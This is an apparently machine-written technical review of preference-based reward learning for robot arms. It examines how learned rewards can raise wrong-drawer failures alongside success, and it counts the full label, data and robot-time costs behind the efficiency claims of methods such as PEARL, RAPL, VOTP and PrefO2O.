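A robot can also succeed more often while getting worse in another way. Luo and colleagues trained the simulated drawer-opening robot with several rewards, then ran the resulting policies on a real Franka arm, which made 120 attempts for each row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
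| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The success rate improved while wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled, so tracking success alone would have missed the increase in these failures. The 14-point gap between Robometer and the true reward has a 95% range of about 4 to 25 points. In simulation, RoboReward's larger model also raised both success, by 5.9 points, and wrong-drawer failures, by 11.6 points.

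A simple formula explains why both rates rise. If training increases the reward but keeps the policy close to where it started, the new frequency of an outcome c is

p′(c) = p(c) × M(c) / M,

where p(c) is its old frequency, M(c) is the average of exp(r/β) over attempts with that outcome, and M is the average over all attempts. A smaller β allows the policy to change more.

At the start, the simulated robot succeeded in 17% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14%. Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for other failures. Suppose β is 0.5 and every attempt gets its group's average score. The three values of M(c) are then 3.60, 3.39 and 1.43, and M is 2.08. Success rises to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures to about 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to 47%. In the actual training runs, success rose to 27% and wrong-drawer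 failures to 25%. Both became more common because both scored far above the average attempt, though successes scored higher than wrong-drawer failures.

### A check before training

The formula suggests a test that needs only the starting policy. A tester runs the policy a few hundred times, sorts the attempts by outcome, and scores them with the reward model. If a kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt, so the tester compares its score with the overall average.

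When the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one, it chose a cube mainly by position, so wrong stacks took the place of right ones. In one arrangement, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and right ones 0.55, and training raised the share of attempts that ended in a wrong stack from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, the test predicted no increase in wrong stacks, and they disappeared.

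The test predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In a related set of drawer experiments, the gap between the wrong-drawer score and the average score had a correlation of 0.80 with the change in wrong-drawer failures. The reward model's accuracy at ranking successes above those failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with that change. The test works only for failures that somebody thought to label as a separate group, and the results come from just two tasks.

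Luo and colleagues also found a fix for robots that train in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and redraws the images. Robometer then scores the new images, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the right drawer in 18.3% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 10.8%, about the same as policies trained with the true reward.

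Outside a simulator, a laboratory could have a second reward model score the trained robot. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robot policies, proposes a panel of judges not used in training. It says there is little research on how far a robot can optimise a learned judge before the score stops reflecting the task. A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Robometer and RoboReward would both have approved many of the attempts on the wrong drawer, an error that a person watching the videos would notice at once.

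## Counting the full cost in labels and data

A reward that passes all four checks may still have cost more than a laboratory can afford. Papers usually state efficiency as the number of preference labels for the new task, or as a multiple of what an older method needed. Either figure can leave out labels from earlier tasks, the work of making the recordings, and information taken from the benchmark's true reward. Five questions bring these costs to light:

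1. How many labels did the method use in total, including labels for earlier tasks and labels that helped to produce the recordings?
2. Did people or a program give them?
3. What else did someone have to supply, such as demonstrations or images of the finished task?
4. How long did a robot or simulator have to run?
5. Which older method sets the multiple, and did the researchers also try that method with fewer labels?

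### Six methods in one table

The table answers the first four questions for one experiment with each method. The tasks differ, so it doesn't rank the methods.

| Method and test | Labels for the target | Labels from other tasks or robots | Who gave them | Demonstrations and other recordings | Robot or simulator time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot method, simulated drawer | 1,000 | 1,500,000 | Program | 13,000 episodes of earlier tasks | About 500,000 steps until the last label |
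| PEARL, simulated drawer | 0 for the transfer, 4,000 to make the recordings | 6 | Program | 2 expert and 2 random source segments | 400,000 steps to make the recordings |
| RAPL, each task on a real arm | 20 rankings | 0 | The user | 100 demonstrations, plus attempts to rank | Only the attempts to rank |
| VOTP, real drawer | 10 | 0 | One person | 50 demonstrations, 3,000 unlabelled pairs | No new trials |
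| PrefO2O, simulated Meta-World task | 0 | 300 | People | Source recordings from policies of varying skill | New trials throughout training |
| X-RLHF, simulated medium stick | 0 | 5,000 | Program | 600 videos of three other bodies | New trials throughout training |

PEARL, PrefO2O and X-RLHF all use no labels for the transfer itself, but PEARL's recordings came from robots that had already learned from labels on the target task. On a window-opening task, Liu and colleagues compared PEARL with an ordinary reward model given 100 scripted labels. The run that produced the recordings had used 2,000 labels. The comparison is fair because both methods trained on the same recordings. But a laboratory without such recordings would have to obtain them before PEARL could save it the 100 labels.

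PEARL's two transfers on Robomimic avoid this problem because people provided the demonstrations, though this takes the operators' time. For each task, six operators of differing skill gave 50 demonstrations each, for a total of 300.

### How many labels the few-shot method used

Two later papers disagree about the pre-training in Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot method. Liu and colleagues put it at 1.5 million labels, while Wang and colleagues, who developed PrefO2O, put it at roughly ten thousand. The appendix to the original paper settles the matter. Hejna and Sadigh took ten earlier tasks, made 25 variations of each by changing where objects start and finish, and drew 6,000 comparisons from every variation:

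10 × 25 × 6,000 = 1,500,000.

Liu and colleagues are right. Without the 25 variations, the total would still be 60,000, and even the smallest pre-training sets in the paper had at least 40,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues also write, earlier in their paper, that the method needs thousands of labels for each of about ten tasks, which is inconsistent with a total of ten thousand.

According to the same appendix, the reward model had trained on 12 other goals, with 4,000 scripted comparisons for each, before the four users gave their 48 answers each on the reaching task. The total of 48,000 scripted comparisons is 1,000 times the number of answers each user gave for one policy.

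We don't know how many pre-training labels the method needs. The minimum could be far below 1.5 million, but Hejna and Sadigh did not try a smaller set on Meta-World. Wang and colleagues found that the method did poorly with 300 source labels, though they also used three source tasks instead of ten.

### When pre-training pays off

Let S be the number of pre-training labels, B the number an older method needs for each new task, and T the number the pre-trained method needs. If every label costs the same, pre-training has paid for itself after

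n = S / (B − T)

new tasks.

Hejna and Sadigh report in their main text that PEBBLE needs 25,000 labels to open a drawer. If their method needs a twentieth of that, or 1,250, it would save 23,750 labels on each new task of this size and offset 1.5 million pre-training labels after about 63 tasks. With ten thousand pre-training labels, it would need fewer labels in total than PEBBLE even for a single task.

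The experiments used slightly different numbers. The few-shot method had 1,000 labels for the drawer and PEBBLE had 20,000, which moves the break-even point to 79 tasks. It depends even more on which task one picks:

| New task | PEBBLE | Few-shot method | Labels saved | Tasks needed to recover 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a window or a door | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 | 395 |
| Unlocking a door or pressing a button | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 | 158 |
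| Opening a drawer | 20,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 | 79 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 50,000 | 2,500 | 47,500 | 32 |

On the six tasks that Hejna and Sadigh tested, their few-shot method used 4,900 new labels and PEBBLE used 98,000. With pre-training included, the few-shot total is about 15 times PEBBLE's. At the average saving per task, it would take 97 tasks for the labels saved to make up for those used in pre-training, and Meta-World has only 50 tasks.

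This calculation counts a label from a program the same as a label from a person, which overstates the human effort the few-shot method needs if the earlier tasks already have rewards. It is the right calculation for a laboratory that would have to ask people about the earlier tasks too. At seven seconds each, 1.5 million answers would take about 2,900 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.

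### How the baseline sets the multiple

A claim such as "20 times fewer labels" compares two label budgets at which two methods do equally well. Suppose a new method reaches 80% success with 100 labels and an older one needs 400, a fourfold saving. If the researchers test the older method only with its usual 2,000 labels, they will see the same 80% and may report a twentyfold saving. To avoid this, they would have to test both methods with several budgets and find the fewest labels each needs to reach the same success rate.

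How many labels VOTP saves depends on the method it is compared with, as its results on opening a simulated door show. With ten labels, VOTP succeeded in 84.0% of trials, slightly more than a policy trained on the true reward. Luu and colleagues report that earlier work on Meta-World typically used up to 10,000 labels, so one could claim a thousandfold saving. They also found that an ordinary reward model needs only about 1,000 labels to match the true reward on this benchmark, which makes the saving a hundredfold. The older method that builds ranked lists also succeeded in 84.0% of trials with ten labels, so VOTP saved no labels over that method on this task.

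VOTP averaged 67.6% across four Meta-World tasks, compared with 64.0% for the ranked-list method. Most of its advantage came from one task, sliding a plate, where it scored 57.6% and the ranked-list method scored 38.0%. VOTP did worse than the ranked-list method on sweeping.

The size of a saving depends on the unit counted as well as the baseline. Tian and colleagues report that RAPL needed five times less human data on real robot arms, because 20 human rankings did about as well with RAPL as 100 did when used to adjust the policy directly. But each RAPL ranking orders three videos, which gives three ordered pairs, while the direct method learns from single pairs. If its 100 rankings were pairs, as this suggests, the user judged 60 ordered pairs for RAPL and 100 for the direct method. That makes the saving fivefold in rankings but only about 1.7-fold in ordered pairs.

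Researchers also change the baseline. Hejna and Sadigh ran PEBBLE with shorter segments and more frequent reward updates, which they found improved it. They also left out its initial stage of task-free exploration after finding that it made little difference for robot arms. These changes seem reasonable, but the resulting multiple applies to their version of PEBBLE.

### Why labelling every pair gets expensive

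PEARL's formulation assumes a label for every pair of source segments. With M segments there are

M(M − 1) / 2

pairs, so doubling the number of segments roughly quadruples the work. Four segments need 6 labels, 16 need 120 and 100 need 4,950. At seven seconds each, that is less than a minute, 14 minutes and almost ten hours.

Liu and colleagues reply that their method doesn't need all of these labels, because the matching usually links a target segment to very few source segments. In their example with four segments per task, only one of the 16 entries that determine a target label is above zero, so a missing label elsewhere would do no harm. But if the label for that entry is missing, the target pair gets no label, and Liu and colleagues did not test how often that would happen.

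Sorting 100 segments into a ranked list would take at most 573 answers instead of 4,950, if the answers never contradict one another. There is little reason to do even this for PEARL, since using 16 source segments gave no better labels than using 4.

X-RLHF labels only a sample of the possible video pairs. Mattson and colleagues used 600 videos, which can form 179,700 pairs, and the 5,000 labels cover less than 3% of them.

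### Scripted and human labels

The number of labels a method needs from a simulated teacher is hard to convert into the number it would need from people. In 2021, the *B-Pref* benchmark introduced simulated teachers that make mistakes, and methods that had done well with perfect answers often did poorly. Perfect teachers are still common. Luu and colleagues used one for most of their simulated tests in 2026, citing common practice.

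A rough conversion is possible with the formula for uncertainty, H(p), that measures how much one answer contains. Suppose a person declines to answer a share s of the questions and gets a share e of the rest wrong at random. On evenly matched pairs, replacing the information in one perfect label then takes at least

1 / [(1 − s)(1 − H(e))]

questions. With 10% of answers wrong and no refusals, that is 1.9 questions. With 25% wrong, the error rate above which Hejna and Sadigh's users began to get worse robots, it is 5.3. In the 2025 tests by Kadokawa and colleagues, people couldn't decide on around 60% of the hardest pairs. If a fifth of their remaining answers were wrong, each perfect label would correspond to nine questions. A method that needs 1,000 scripted labels might therefore need anything from about 1,000 to 9,000 questions to a person, depending largely on how well it avoids pairs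 that people can't judge.

A label that disagrees with the true reward isn't always a mistake, however. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) sometimes preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the robot in the other clip moved clumsily. For one set of recordings of a hopping robot, Luu and colleagues found that even large numbers of scripted labels didn't work for any of the methods they compared. They switched to human labels, and ten were enough for VOTP to match the true reward. Scripted labels can therefore make a method look worse as well as better.

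The people in these studies were also rarely ordinary users. Hejna and Sadigh's main user already knew both the method and the benchmarks, and their other three had worked on robot learning. The labels for PrefO2O came from graduate students and staff who had seen robot arms at work. Luu and colleagues tested four people without a robotics background, and success rates barely changed, but the tasks had obvious goals such as opening a door. People may disagree more about whether a robot handles a cup politely.

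### How long labelling takes

Hejna and Sadigh report session lengths but not the time per answer, but their set-up lets us work it out. The expert user trained four policies side by side, two with each method, and answered separate questions for each policy. For the door-closing task, the user answered a total of 400 questions in about an hour, or nine seconds each. The other tasks took 9 to 11 seconds per question. These figures include any time the user spent waiting for the robots to train.

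| Study | What people judged | Time per answer | Time for 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadokawa and colleagues | Pairs of clips of a four-legged robot | 7 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Pairs of clips from simulated tasks | 9 to 11 seconds | 15 to 18 minutes |
| Shankar and colleagues | Pairs of videos of an assistive robot, judged by adults with paralysis | 44 seconds | 73 minutes |
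| Tian and colleagues | Rankings of videos from a real arm | About 2.4 minutes | 4 hours |

The last row assumes an eight-hour day, since Tian and colleagues report only that 200 rankings for one task took about a day. Much of that time may have gone into running the robot and putting objects back, because watching three short videos doesn't take two minutes. So on real hardware, the number of answers can be a poor measure of the work involved.

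By this estimate, a user who gives 20 rankings instead of 100 saves a little over three hours. RAPL's starting policies also needed 100 demonstrations per task. If each took two minutes to record and reset, the demonstrations for one task would take about as much time as the user saved on rankings. Both versions in the comparison needed those demonstrations, so the difference between them stays the same, but the demonstrations add to the total time needed to get a robot that handles a cup as the user likes.

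Running the robot can take longer than labeling. In the simulated drawer task, Hejna and Sadigh collected ten labels every 5,000 steps, so they needed about 500,000 steps to collect all 1,000. Luu and colleagues' real arm takes ten steps per second. At that speed, 500,000 steps would take almost 14 hours, not counting pauses to reset the drawer, while a person could give 1,000 labels in about two hours. On a physical robot, halving the labels would not be worth doubling the steps.

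### Costs outside the label count

XTriplets and XIRL-Buckets need images of the finished task and X-RLHF doesn't, so comparing the three methods by labels alone is unfair to X-RLHF. Goal images are easy to supply when the goal is three blocks in a zone, but harder when success depends on something a single image doesn't show, such as whether the robot stirred a pot.

These methods also often use expert behaviour. Of the 13,000 episodes used to pre-train the few-shot method, 3,750 came from the benchmark's expert policy for the exact variation in question, with a little noise added. PEARL's source segments in Robomimic included the two best recordings from the whole dataset, which someone has to identify first. RAPL's simulated tests used ten expert demonstrations to compute the reward.

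The simulated RAPL policies also received the true state of the scene instead of camera images. In the task with two objects, this was a list of 18 numbers that included the objects' exact positions and distances from the goal. Tian and colleagues did this for every method so that differences in vision wouldn't obscure differences between rewards. This is a sound way to compare rewards, but it makes learning the policy easier than it would be in a kitchen. On the real arms, RAPL's policies used camera images. Tian and colleagues also chose the videos for ranking so that low, middling and high true rewards were about equally common, whereas a user with a new robot would mostly see failures.

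PrefO2O's hardware test also required extra setup. The policies needed object positions in the same form as in the simulator, so Wang and colleagues calibrated two cameras and put printed markers in the trays.

The labels needed for tuning are the easiest to overlook. VOTP discards pseudo-labels that score below a cut-off, which Luu and colleagues set at 0.35 to 0.45 on Meta-World, 0.15 or 0.2 for walking and hopping robots, and 0.6 on the real arm. They recommend picking a value within the range of scores that the method produces, which takes no labels. But a laboratory that wanted to compare the results of three cut-offs would have to train a policy with each one and judge the policies' attempts. With 25 attempts per policy, as in the simulated tests, that would take 75 human judgements, compared with the ten that the method learns from.

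PEARL has similar settings, including the weight on its noise term, which was 0.3 for transfer from button pressing to door closing and 0.1 for all the other transfers. Someone without a true reward or any labels for door closing could not tell from the results that this task needed a different value. Wang and colleagues kept PrefO2O's settings the same in all their experiments, which makes its claim of zero target labels more convincing in this respect.

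### Labels collected once and used again

The best reply to this accounting is that source labels are a one-off expense. Wang and colleagues argue that robots can accumulate knowledge of what people prefer and reuse it, so the cost per task falls as the number of tasks grows. Hejna and Sadigh can add that their 1.5 million labels took no human effort, because a program computed them from rewards that already existed. If a source label costs a fraction c of what a new label costs, the break-even point becomes

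n = cS / (B − T).

If each source label costs a thousandth as much as a new one, 1.5 million source labels cost the same as 1,500 new ones, and pre-training recovers that cost during the first task in every row of the break-even table.

This reply is persuasive for a laboratory that already has the rewards, but somebody had to write one for each of the ten earlier tasks, which is the work that preference learning is supposed to make unnecessary. A team that can write rewards for opening windows and drawers can probably write one for opening a door. Pre-training would be most valuable if easily written rewards helped a robot learn preferences that are hard to put into a formula, such as handling a bag gently. Hejna and Sadigh's experiments don't test this, because their new tasks were of the same kind as the old ones.

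The break-even estimate also assumes that every new task benefits from pre-training. If only half do, and the rest need as many labels as they would without it, the average saving halves and the break-even point doubles, from 79 drawer-sized tasks to 158 when people give all the labels. When the expert user taught a robot to close a door, pre-training seems to have led it towards a harder way of doing the task.

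The reply works better for PrefO2O, which used only 300 source labels, given by people. At seven seconds each, they take 35 minutes. Reusing them saves at least that much labelling after three new tasks if each would otherwise need 100 labels, or after one if it would need 1,000. Wang and colleagues also tried transfer from a single source task, with 100 labels. This was usually worse than transfer from three, but sometimes came close, depending on how well the two tasks matched. A laboratory could therefore start by labelling only the source task most similar to its new one, which would take 12 minutes, and then decide whether to collect more labels.
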